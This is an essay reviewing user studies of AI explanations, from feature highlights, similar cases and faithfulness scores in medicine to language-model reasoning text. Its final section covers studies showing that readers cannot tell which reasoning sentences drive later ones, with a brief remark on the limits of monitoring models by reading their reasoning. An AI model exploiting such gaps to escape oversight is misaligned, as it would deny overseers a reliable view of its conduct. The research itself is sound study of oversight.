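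Guo and colleagues tested their ideas on data from two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlights raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations added little useful information to what people had already taken from the text. These explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points.

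The contrast fits the theory, but the result for random highlights does not. Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the uncertainty range for this estimate overlaps with the range for the real highlights. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. They may have made people read more carefully, or the real highlights may have worked partly for reasons unrelated to their content.

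### Testing intuition about incomes

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested the role of people's own knowledge, which they call intuition, in an experiment with 242 US adults. Participants decided whether a person earned more than $50,000, given only the person's age and level of education. They also saw a prediction and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves instead of using a real model.

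One hypothesis was that people without relevant intuition would agree with the predictions more often. The 106 participants who saw the labels "feature A" and "feature B" instead of "age" and "education" agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real labels (p < 0.001).

The size and even the direction of this difference depend on the predictions the researchers chose. They made half of the predictions contradict common intuition, and people who saw the real labels mostly rejected that half, which lowered their average agreement. If every prediction had been intuitive, these people would probably have agreed more often than people who saw anonymous features. The researchers describe the result as over-reliance, but the profiles were constructed, so there were no real incomes to check anyone's agreement against.

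The other hypothesis was that people would agree more when an explanation matched their intuitions. Here the researchers looked at the 70 participants who believed both that education matters more than age and that more of either goes with a higher income. Every profile described either a young person with a master's degree or an older person who had only attended middle school. These participants would expect the graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less. The researchers split the hypothesis into three comparisons, each with the first row of the table:

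| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Is the feature the more relevant one? | Does it point towards the prediction? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | Education | Yes | Yes | 90.7% |
| As expected | Age | No | No | 83.6% |
| Opposite | Age | No | Yes | 25.0% |
| Opposite | Education | Yes | No | 22.1% |

All three differences were significant, but only the comparison of the first two rows isolates the effect of the explanation. The predictions in those rows are identical, so the seven-point difference (p = 0.017) must come from the highlighted feature. In the last two rows, as Chen, Feng and colleagues point out, the prediction itself contradicts what participants believed, so they would probably have rejected it whatever the explanation.

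Each of the 70 people judged two profiles per row, making 140 decisions per row, so the effect of the explanation amounts to ten decisions. Agreement depended mainly on whether people found the answer believable. An implausible reason for a believable answer put off only a few of them, even though it was the only warning they had that something might be wrong with the prediction.

### Similar cases instead of feature scores

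If a feature attribution chart contains no direct evidence about errors, an explanation that includes some should be more useful. A 2023 think-aloud study by a different team, Chen, Liao and colleagues, supports this. Participants first judged 16 incomes or biographies on their own, then judged them again with the model's prediction and an explanation. For half the cases, the explanation showed LIME feature scores. For the other half, it showed the two most similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

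The researchers selected the cases so that the model was right 62.5% of the time. The participants' accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Alone | With feature scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Feature scores did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. With similar cases, people did better than they had alone, although the improvement was only marginally significant for incomes (p = 0.07, compared with 0.04 for biographies). They also did better than the model.

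The types of explanation differed most when the model was wrong. Across the two tasks, people who had been right on their own then kept the right answer 13 of 31 times when shown feature scores and 24 of 38 times when shown similar cases. Feature scores did better when the person had been wrong and the model was right. People then switched to the right answer 25 of 35 times, compared with 26 of 42 times when shown similar cases. If feature scores made people more willing to follow the model, that would explain both results.

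Some participants said that coloured words in a biography drew their eyes away from the rest of the text, and one complained that the highlights made them "think less". Participants' comments also suggest that people who had no strong view of their own often looked for something to object to, found nothing and accepted the prediction. One participant noticed that the model had highlighted medical words in the biography of a supposed professor, decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the answer. When the explanation showed similar cases instead of highlighted words, people found it easier to form an opinion before looking at it.

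Similar cases also provided better evidence. The model had sometimes misjudged both of them, but only when its current prediction was also wrong. In these situations, participants answered correctly 20 times out of 23. On the income task, accepting the prediction unless the model was wrong on both similar cases would have given an accuracy of 75% on the paper's data, which is higher than the participants achieved. Nobody could have known beforehand that errors on both cases would be such a reliable warning, and they might be less reliable with other cases. But the result suggests that much of the benefit came from the true answers, which LIME's scores don't include.

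Chen, Feng and colleagues had recommended including this kind of information, such as how often a model is right when it relies on a particular word. Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the similar cases either, because it already knows how features relate to outcomes. The participants did not know this, and the cases taught them something about it.

The researchers stress that the study's numbers are exploratory. Each task had only 13 participants, and none saw predictions without explanations, so the harm done when the model was wrong may come from the prediction rather than the feature scores. The comparison between the two types of explanation is stronger because the same people used both in random order.

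### Showing only the reasons a reader considers relevant

If people find highlights more helpful when they match their own, a designer could show only the matching ones. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Selective Explanations*. They asked either the decision-makers themselves or a panel of similar people which features were relevant to a decision, then used the answers to choose which of the model's reasons to present. The method showed promise in reducing over-reliance and improving decisions, and it improved people's impressions of the AI. The researchers attributed some of the benefit to asking decision-makers for their own input, which may have made them think about the task before they saw the model's reasons.

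The gain is plausible because a chart with fewer distractions leaves people more attention for features they understand. But filtering features by relevance can also hide the model's use of irrelevant ones. This is a serious drawback because knowing what is relevant helps readers catch errors mainly when they can see that the model used something irrelevant.

The bank model that penalises an applicant for her postcode shows what could go wrong. In an invented case, the average approval score is 0.60, and the applicant receives

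0.60 − 0.06 (debts) − 0.04 (income) − 0.15 (postcode) = 0.35

A loan officer who considers postcodes irrelevant would see only the debts and the income. Both reasons are true and sensible, but together they account for only 0.10 of the 0.25 the applicant lost. The officer would probably approve of the explanation, and the applicant would never learn what she should contest.

A filter can also hide a reason that seems strange but is good. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that gave a lot of weight to the word "Chicago". The weighting makes sense, though it looks like a mistake, because the fake reviews in the data were about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who saw the word highlighted could learn something about how people write fake reviews, but the filter would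 hide it from anyone who had told the system that place names are irrelevant.

The bank could show the reasons that don't pass the filter in grey instead of deleting them, or add a bar for them labelled "other features: −0.15". The loan officer would then have a short chart of familiar reasons and could also see that most of the lost points came from other features.

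## Laypeople and domain experts given the same explanation

A filter that shows only relevant reasons works only if the reader knows what is relevant. A doctor usually knows which part of a chest X-ray matters for a diagnosis, but a patient has to trust the area the model highlights. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested how knowledge of the subject affects people's trust in a model. Its groups differed in that knowledge, whereas the robot study compared people with and without AI training.

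### Butterflies and chest X-rays

The participants were 22 doctors and 22 computer science students, and each group was expert in some tasks and not in others. One task was to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught only the students the difference (males have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins), so the students were the experts. Another task was to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, and the researchers taught both groups how to do this. The last task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on an X-ray. The researchers taught this to neither group, but the doctors had learned it in medical school.

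Each task had four images. For each one, participants first classified the image themselves, then saw an explanation of a model's prediction. They then rated whether they would recommend the model to a company or regulator, on a scale from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (2). The researchers told participants that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

The explanation had two parts. One was a highlighted region, which either matched what an expert would look at or was irrelevant. Han and colleagues call this match "alignment", and it amounts to plausibility to an expert. The other was a number for faithfulness, the F-score:

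F-score = nearby inputs on which the explanation and the model give similar outputs / all nearby inputs tested

A nearby input is a slightly altered version of the image. If the explanation reproduces the model's output on 95 of 100 such versions, the F-score is 0.95.

The researchers could vary the two parts independently because there was no real model. They drew the highlights in a graphics program and assigned F-scores that were either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The table shows how much each change raised the average rating. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after a correction for the study's 36 tests.

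| Change in the explanation | Butterfly sex: doctors (untaught) | Butterfly sex: students (taught) | X-rays: students | X-rays: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible instead of irrelevant highlight, high F-score | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Plausible instead of irrelevant highlight, low F-score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| High instead of low F-score, plausible highlight | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
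| High instead of low F-score, irrelevant highlight | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The paper prints the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05/36 is about 0.0014, and the asterisks match the larger figure.

Plausible highlights significantly raised experts' trust ratings in all eight comparisons, including four from the viceroy task, where both groups were experts. The F-score had no significant effect on their ratings.

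The evidence that laypeople's trust followed faithfulness is much weaker. A high F-score significantly raised their ratings in only one of four comparisons, and in neither of the two on X-rays. For X-rays with a plausible highlight, the F-score made a bigger difference to doctors' ratings (0.82) than to students' (0.32). Han and colleagues also compared the two groups' ratings directly and found a significant difference in three of the eight cases where they expected one.

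The doctors appear in the table as both laypeople and experts. They paid attention to the F-score when they knew nothing about butterflies, and mainly to the highlights when they could read the image. This suggests that the pattern depends on what people know about the task, not on their profession.

### How laypeople could detect faithfulness

Nobody can tell from a highlighted lung whether a model used that part of the image. The laypeople in Han and colleagues' study could use the F-score for this, because the researchers had just explained what it meant. One student relied on it for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". An ordinary heatmap has no such score. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with offensive tweets, users of the best classifier reported the same trust whether the highlighted words were faithful or random. The laypeople in Han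 and colleagues' study were therefore responding to the F-score labels, which were all invented.

Han and colleagues' conclusion that laypeople are right to focus on faithfulness is only partly correct. A high F-score is a reason to believe the explanation, but not necessarily to recommend the model. If a faithful explanation highlights the background of the image, the reader has learned that the model relies on the wrong part of the image and should trust it less. If the F-score is 0.05, the highlight reveals almost nothing about the model and should not affect the rating.

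An ideal reader would respond to the highlights when the F-score is high and ignore them when it is low. But plausible highlights still raised the experts' ratings by about a point when the F-score was low, which is close to belief bias. The effect was somewhat smaller than at a high F-score in all four groups of experts, falling from 1.81 to 1.11 for doctors judging X-rays. None of the 36 tests examined this difference, so it may be due to chance.

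The researchers also kept laypeople only if they had classified all four images wrongly, and experts only if they had classified all four correctly. This makes the contrast clearer, but it leaves out people with partial knowledge, such as a patient who has read about her illness or a doctor who rarely looks at X-rays. Many people who receive explanations have partial knowledge.

The filter for laypeople is also puzzling. Someone who guesses between two answers has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four wrong, so only one or two of 22 people should have remained. Yet the averages in the table fit groups of 22 students and 20 doctors (for example, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.09 are 5/22, 7/22 and 2/22). Perhaps participants could answer "don't know" and the researchers counted this as wrong. If not, the filter can't have worked as the paper describes.

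### What experts say they want

Doctors in the X-ray task relied mostly on the highlighted anatomy, but experts name many more criteria when researchers ask them what makes an explanation good. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, used a Delphi study, in which a panel answers a questionnaire and then rates a revised version based on the first answers. The 39 participants were clinicians, AI developers and theorists such as psychologists and philosophers, and 18 took part in both rounds.

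The first round listed 21 attributes of a good explanation in health care, taken from the literature. An attribute passed if more than 70% of participants rated its importance at 5 or higher on a seven-point scale, and 17 did. The panel added one, and rated all 18 in the second round. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Rated 5 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Suits the purpose of the explanation | 97% |
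| Comprehensible | 94% |
| Informative | 94% |
| Communicates uncertainty | 91% |
| Faithful to the AI system | 84% |
| Interactive | 75% |
| Contrastive ("Why this and not that?") | 72% |
| Counterfactual ("What if?") | 66% |

The panel placed faithfulness below comprehensibility, but the gap was about three of the 32 people in the second round. The high pass rate is more informative, because people could rate an attribute as important without saying what they would give up for it. A doctor who rates both "comprehensible" and "faithful" as important hasn't said which she would choose when a simple explanation leaves out how two features interact. The panel was also too small to compare clinicians with developers, and it included no patients.

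Some of the lower ratings reflect doubts about feasibility. Developers in particular commented that causal explanations are hard to produce for models that haven't learned causes. Although "interactive" ranked fairly low, participants who saw two sample explanations often said they would like to ask follow-up questions.

This wish was much stronger in the interviews for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*. All 26 medical and policy practitioners looked at feature attributions for individual predictions, usually the top five to eight features. They liked having some insight into the model, but 24 of them suggested a dialogue before the interviewers mentioned it, and one more agreed when asked. They imagined questioning the model as they would a colleague about a diagnosis or a risk assessment. Most didn't want to choose an explanation method themselves, which is understandable, since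 only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME and none understood those of any other method.

The paper illustrates the idea with an invented conversation about lung cancer. A user learns that the model rated some older women as high-risk mainly because they smoked, but also because they lived in large cities. When the user expresses surprise about the cities, the system runs another test and reports that changing this feature reverses the prediction for 4 of the 15 women. The test checks whether the model uses the feature, whereas a fixed chart would have left the user to accept or reject the strange reason without checking.

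Twenty-four of the 26 also disliked not knowing how accurate the explanations were. One asked, "How do you expect me to use it meaningfully?" The F-score roughly measures this, yet the doctors who received it in Han and colleagues' experiment mostly relied on the highlights. One considered the heatmaps "more important than any F value stats". But the doctors in the interviews used explanation tools regularly and had come to worry about errors, while those in the experiment had only just learned what an F-score was.

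### Ward managers and an AI's scheduling advice

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller et al., 2026) compared what experts said about explanations with what they did. The 16 participants worked at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up the shift plans, and four were nurses.

The system suggested changes to the schedule of a fictitious ward with 22 nurses, such as giving someone a day off. It used fixed rules to reduce penalties for poor staffing and working-time violations. Each participant judged six suggestions with explanations and six without, in random order, while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each explanation was a short phrase, such as "reduction of overstaffing", that named the penalty the change reduced most. The explanations were therefore faithful, though not very detailed.

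| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted (of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of gaze on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of gaze on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Only the shifts in gaze were significant. In the interviews, most comments about the explanations were positive, and several people said the explanations made them more willing to follow the advice. But participants didn't accept noticeably more of the advice, and their questionnaire ratings of trust and user experience hardly changed. Three people had missed the explanations entirely.

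Rollwagen and colleagues think that the explanations replaced people's own checking of the schedule and reassured them, much as placebic explanations do. The gaze data fit this view. With explanations, people spent on average about 14 seconds longer on the advice and 20 seconds less on the schedule, while the total time stayed almost the same. However, someone who reads that a change reduces overstaffing knows what to look for and may need less time to check it. The advice area also contained more text. The researchers would have had to include some bad suggestions and count how many were accepted to find out whether people checked less carefully. With 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on acceptance.

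The study also examined uncertainty, which 91% of Kyrimi and colleagues' panel had considered important. The system forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. When the researchers added a shaded band to show the uncertainty of each forecast, average confidence in decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 (p = 0.006). Lower confidence would be appropriate if people had understood the band, but many looked for its highest point instead of its width when asked which day was most uncertain. A note on how to read the band did not solve the problem. One participant thought experienced planners would gain little from being told that the program was uncertain, but also said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan extra staff. The information can therefore be useful when it suggests a specific action.

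### What studies in health care measure

Han and colleagues' experts judged an explanation mainly by whether it matched what they knew. Researchers often use a similar criterion when they evaluate explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, nearly all with medically trained participants. Twenty-five of the studies assessed whether an explanation contained what users expected, but only one assessed whether it gave the model's actual reasons. Some developers may have tested this separately, without users.

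The review also found links between expectedness and users' trust, confidence and intention to use the system, which is consistent with how the experts in Han and colleagues' study behaved. Experts aren't necessarily wrong to respond this way, because a model with familiar reasons may also be better than one with strange reasons.

The effect of greater expertise is less clear. Twenty-five studies had participants with different levels of experience, but only a few analysed the difference, and four looked at performance. One found that senior doctors did better than junior ones, and another found no significant difference. In a third, the most experienced participants gained most when explanations were added to the AI's output, while the least experienced got worse. Many samples were small, and half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer.

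### A biased model and 457 clinicians

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) argues that explanations let clinicians check whether the factors a model uses make medical sense, especially when its errors are systematic rather than random. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

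The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as the cause. They judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians (226) also saw image-based explanations, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The AI changed this as follows:

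| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, which was not a significant difference (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2 points). They may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not prevent the harm.

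According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Doctors know that low bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but a highlighted bone doesn't show that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. Medical knowledge alone may not be enough to work this out, since clinicians also need some idea of how such models go wrong.

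The result seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that doctors gave much lower ratings to models with irrelevant highlights. The difference may come from the task. Han and colleagues asked doctors to judge the model and showed them little besides an obviously good or bad highlight and a number. Jabbour and colleagues asked participants to diagnose a patient, and the explanation was one piece of information among many. Doctors who can spot a bad reason when inspecting a model won't necessarily do so while treating patients, and some participants may have noticed the odd highlight but still let the prediction influence them.

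Explanations also don't seem to add much when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was not significant, and it could be due to looking at the scan again, since the heatmap always came last.

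### When an unfamiliar reason is a warning

Expert knowledge is most useful when unfamiliar reasons are much more common for wrong predictions than for right ones. In an invented example, a model makes 100 diagnoses, 90 of them right, and a doctor sees a heatmap for each. The table shows how often the highlighted area looks strange to her in three situations:

| Situation | Strange highlights on the 10 wrong diagnoses | Strange highlights on the 90 right diagnoses | Share of strange highlights that come with an error |
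|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful heatmaps, and the model's good reasons are familiar | 8 | 9 | 8/17 = 47% |
| Heatmaps unrelated to what the model used | 3 | 27 | 3/30 = 10% |
| Faithful heatmaps, and many of the model's good reasons are new to medicine | 8 | 45 | 8/53 = 15% |

In the first situation, the doctor should look again whenever a highlight seems strange, because nearly half of these diagnoses are wrong. In the second, diagnoses with strange highlights are wrong 10% of the time, the same as all the others. If she rejected every diagnosis with a strange highlight, she would throw out 27 right answers to get rid of three wrong ones. The third situation is the hardest. The heatmaps are accurate and contain a little information about errors, but a doctor who rejected every diagnosis with an unfamiliar reason would lose 45 right ones, including those she could have learned from.

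A doctor can also check a diagnosis without rejecting it. In the third situation, rechecking 53 patients may be worthwhile if it catches eight errors, as long as the doctor has other evidence to go on. Some doctors in Han and colleagues' study seem to have had such cases in mind. When asked whether they preferred accurate or interpretable models, they said accuracy matters more in some situations, especially where medical knowledge is limited.

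A faithfulness test can help to tell the second situation from the other two, but it can't tell the first from the third, because the heatmaps are faithful in both. The extra test in the lung cancer conversation has the same limit. It showed that the model used the fact that the women lived in large cities, but not whether city life raises the risk of lung cancer or hospitals in large cities had simply recorded more of the cases in the training data. To find out, somebody would have to check whether the unfamiliar reason still predicts the disease in other patients, preferably from other hospitals.

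## The reasoning text of language models

Reasoning text, which a language model generates before its answer, reads like someone working through a problem on paper. It typically restates the question, sets out a plan and carries out the steps, with an occasional "Wait" before a correction. A doctor may distrust a heatmap that highlights an unexpected part of the lung, but reasoning text rarely causes that kind of surprise.

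Reasoning text suits most people's idea of a good explanation much better than an attribution chart does. It is fluent, gives reasons in an order readers can follow, and sounds like one side of a conversation, which is the form Miller thinks explanations normally take. It also seems to meet the two main requirements of NLP practitioners. Anyone can read it, and because the model generated it while producing its answer, readers can easily take it for a record of what the model did.

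A language model generates text piece by piece, and each new piece can depend on the question and on anything already written. The answer doesn't have to depend on any particular sentence of the reasoning text. It might come mostly from the question, or from a phrase that a reader would skip, and the reasoning text would look the same. Users often don't see the original reasoning text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show people a summary of it.

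### Which sentence influenced the next one

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. To find out what the right answer was, they deleted one sentence at a time, kept all the others, and had the model generate the later sentence again. If M stands for the next sentence the model generates, then

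sentence c influences sentence t if M(question, sentences 1 to t − 1) differs in meaning from M(question, the same sentences without c)

The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have generated it again. They set the models to always choose the most likely continuation, so that random variation could not change the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

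The reasoning texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, two openly available models from 2025, which had solved 15 school maths problems correctly. Each test question marked one target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced the target. The researchers picked the other three at random from the sentences without influence, rather than choosing them to mislead participants. As a hint, participants saw how the target sentence began when the influential sentence was deleted.

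In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the options:

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | A remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A summary of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | An announcement that the model will first look at the components |

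The correct answer is C. Without that phrase, the model went on to consider what it should find first. B is the obvious choice because it contains the number in the target sentence, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the length of a sprint was also in the original question.

The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and could earn a bonus for good results. On average they answered about 14 or 15 of the 50 questions correctly (29%), while guessing would give 12 or 13. The best participant got 48% right. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who had used AI more or who spent longer on a question.

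Agreement among readers was also a weak sign that they were right. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. The majority was right on 42% of these questions according to the paper's abstract, and on 40%, or ten of the 25, according to its results section. Guessing would get about six right, and with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

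Participants got 38% right on texts from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% on those from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. With Qwen-3, their ideas about what should matter seem to have misled them. In one of its problems, about sheep in several cities, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. Most participants thought this depended on an early sentence that said Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the text repeated that fact just before the target, so deleting the early sentence changed nothing. The right answer was the sentence giving Seattle's 20 sheep.

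These readers had understood the arithmetic but overlooked the repetition. Two features make the test unusually hard, though Levy and colleagues describe the low scores as a universal failure to understand the model's process. Deleting one sentence can't reveal that the model uses a fact if the fact also appears elsewhere. When two continuations are almost equally likely, deleting a filler phrase may change which one the model chooses, and no reader could foresee that.

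The test also covered only effects on the next sentence. Without "let me break this down", the model took a different next step, but it may well have reached the same number of metres. The experiment therefore doesn't show which sentences the final answers depended on, or whether people could identify them. It does show that people can't reliably tell from the text which sentences depend on which, even when the two are only a few lines apart. This matters for proposals to monitor models by reading their reasoning text, which Levy and colleagues mention. A reader who finds a worrying sentence knows that the model generated it, but not whether it led to what the model did next.

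### Bad reasoning for a verdict that people accept

Reasoning text could still be useful if people noticed when it was bad. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this with 800 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and step-by-step reasoning for the verdict. The reasoning came from GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model.

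The researchers left some of the texts intact and put one error into each of the others. Suppose a picture shows a woman taking an umbrella from a stand in a café, and the reasoning concludes that taking it is wrong because it belongs to another guest. An omission would delete the sentence about the owner. A contradiction would add that the umbrella is hers, and a hallucination might add that a man is shouting after her, though the picture shows no such man.

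The 400 situations came from a dataset that labels each one as acceptable or unacceptable. For each situation, one participant saw the dataset's verdict and another saw the opposite one. Most people seem to have shared the dataset's view. When the reasoning was intact, their agreement with its verdict averaged 5.86 out of 7, compared with 2.54 for the opposite verdict. Participants also said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error and, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments:

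| Reasoning | Reported an error: dataset's verdict | Reported an error: opposite verdict | Trust: dataset's verdict | Trust: opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People trusted a system that invented details to support the dataset's verdict (3.02) more than one that argued properly for the opposite verdict (1.97). Across all participants, the correlation between agreement and trust was 0.82. When the system gave the dataset's verdict, a contradiction or hallucination in its reasoning lowered trust by about 1.4 points, while reversing the verdict of a text without such errors lowered it by about 2.5.

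People reported more errors when they disliked the verdict, but they did so in intact texts as well as flawed ones. Contradictions raised the share of people who reported an error by 51 points with the dataset's verdict (from 4% to 55%) and by 55 points with the opposite verdict (from 27% to 82%). The corresponding increases were 47 and 51 points for hallucinations and 27 and 21 for omissions. Disagreement made people more willing to say that something was wrong, but hardly any better at telling flawed reasoning from intact reasoning. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement makes people pay less attention.

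This is partly belief bias and partly reasonable. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so someone who is sure that the verdict is wrong has grounds to suspect an error. The researchers' "clean" texts included arguments for both verdicts on the same situation, so their moral premises can't all have been right, even though the texts were complete, consistent and true to the picture. A participant who has seen only one verdict from a system, and considers it wrong, also has a fair reason not to trust the system with similar cases.

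The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while trust barely changed (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70). Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these averages appear to include the intact texts, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors whether or not the text contained any.

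Omissions were the hardest errors to notice, and they may be the most common. Six models wrote reasoning about 200 situations, and GPT-5.2 classed 56% to 68% of the texts as having an omission, depending on which model wrote them. People's ideas about explanations help explain why they overlook omissions, because someone who expects an explanation to be selective won't find a missing step odd. Some omitted steps may also have been too obvious to state, in which case the reader missed little.

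Readers might do better if they knew what to look for. When Park and colleagues asked a language model the same general question they had asked participants, it found 31% of the omissions. When they also gave it definitions of the three errors, it found 79%, with no more false alarms. They did not test whether the definitions would help people. Their participants had already received more prompting than ordinary users, who don't see a question about errors next to every answer.

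### Answers that readers can't check

Readers have their own opinions on moral questions, but Palod and colleagues studied how people judge answers they can't work out themselves. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school and knew the basics, but would rarely be able to solve such problems.

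Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. The study had five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning text, and the third a summary of it. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments afterwards.

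The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. As there were equally many right and wrong answers,

false trust = wrong answers accepted / (right answers accepted + wrong answers accepted)

For the reasoning text, this gives 54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0) = 41.9%. Someone who accepted everything would score 50%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
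|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning text accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. Less of their trust was therefore misplaced, yet the researchers write that reasoning text increased false trust. They concede in a footnote that false trust was highest with the answer alone, and attribute this to participants' limited knowledge. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, and only by about four percentage points.

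Reasoning text still isn't a good safeguard, because people who read it accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The comparison is also imprecise. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. The gain in right answers accepted is just outside this margin, but most of the other differences are well within it. The true margin is somewhat wider, because each person made eight judgments and these aren't fully independent.

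The ratings of helpfulness are more worrying, because participants rated plausible arguments written afterward above the text the model had actually generated. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning texts. A different model wrote the arguments after the answer already existed, so they could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it. A tidy justification fits the common idea of a good explanation even better than reasoning text does, and the reasoning text's length and detours probably lowered its ratings.

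People who found a reasoning text helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing text may have helped people spot wrong answers, perhaps because DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was more muddled on the problems it got wrong. But people may also have called a text unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

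### What readers already know

Before seeing each answer, participants in this experiment said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly:

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning text | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
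| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone, which they could compare with their own. Reasoning text and two-sided arguments may have confused them, but some of these percentages could come from as few as 13 judgments. Two-sided arguments worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem. Palod and colleagues also recommend them for people who could not solve it, but reasoning text did slightly better for that group and produced less false trust (43.9% against 45.9%).

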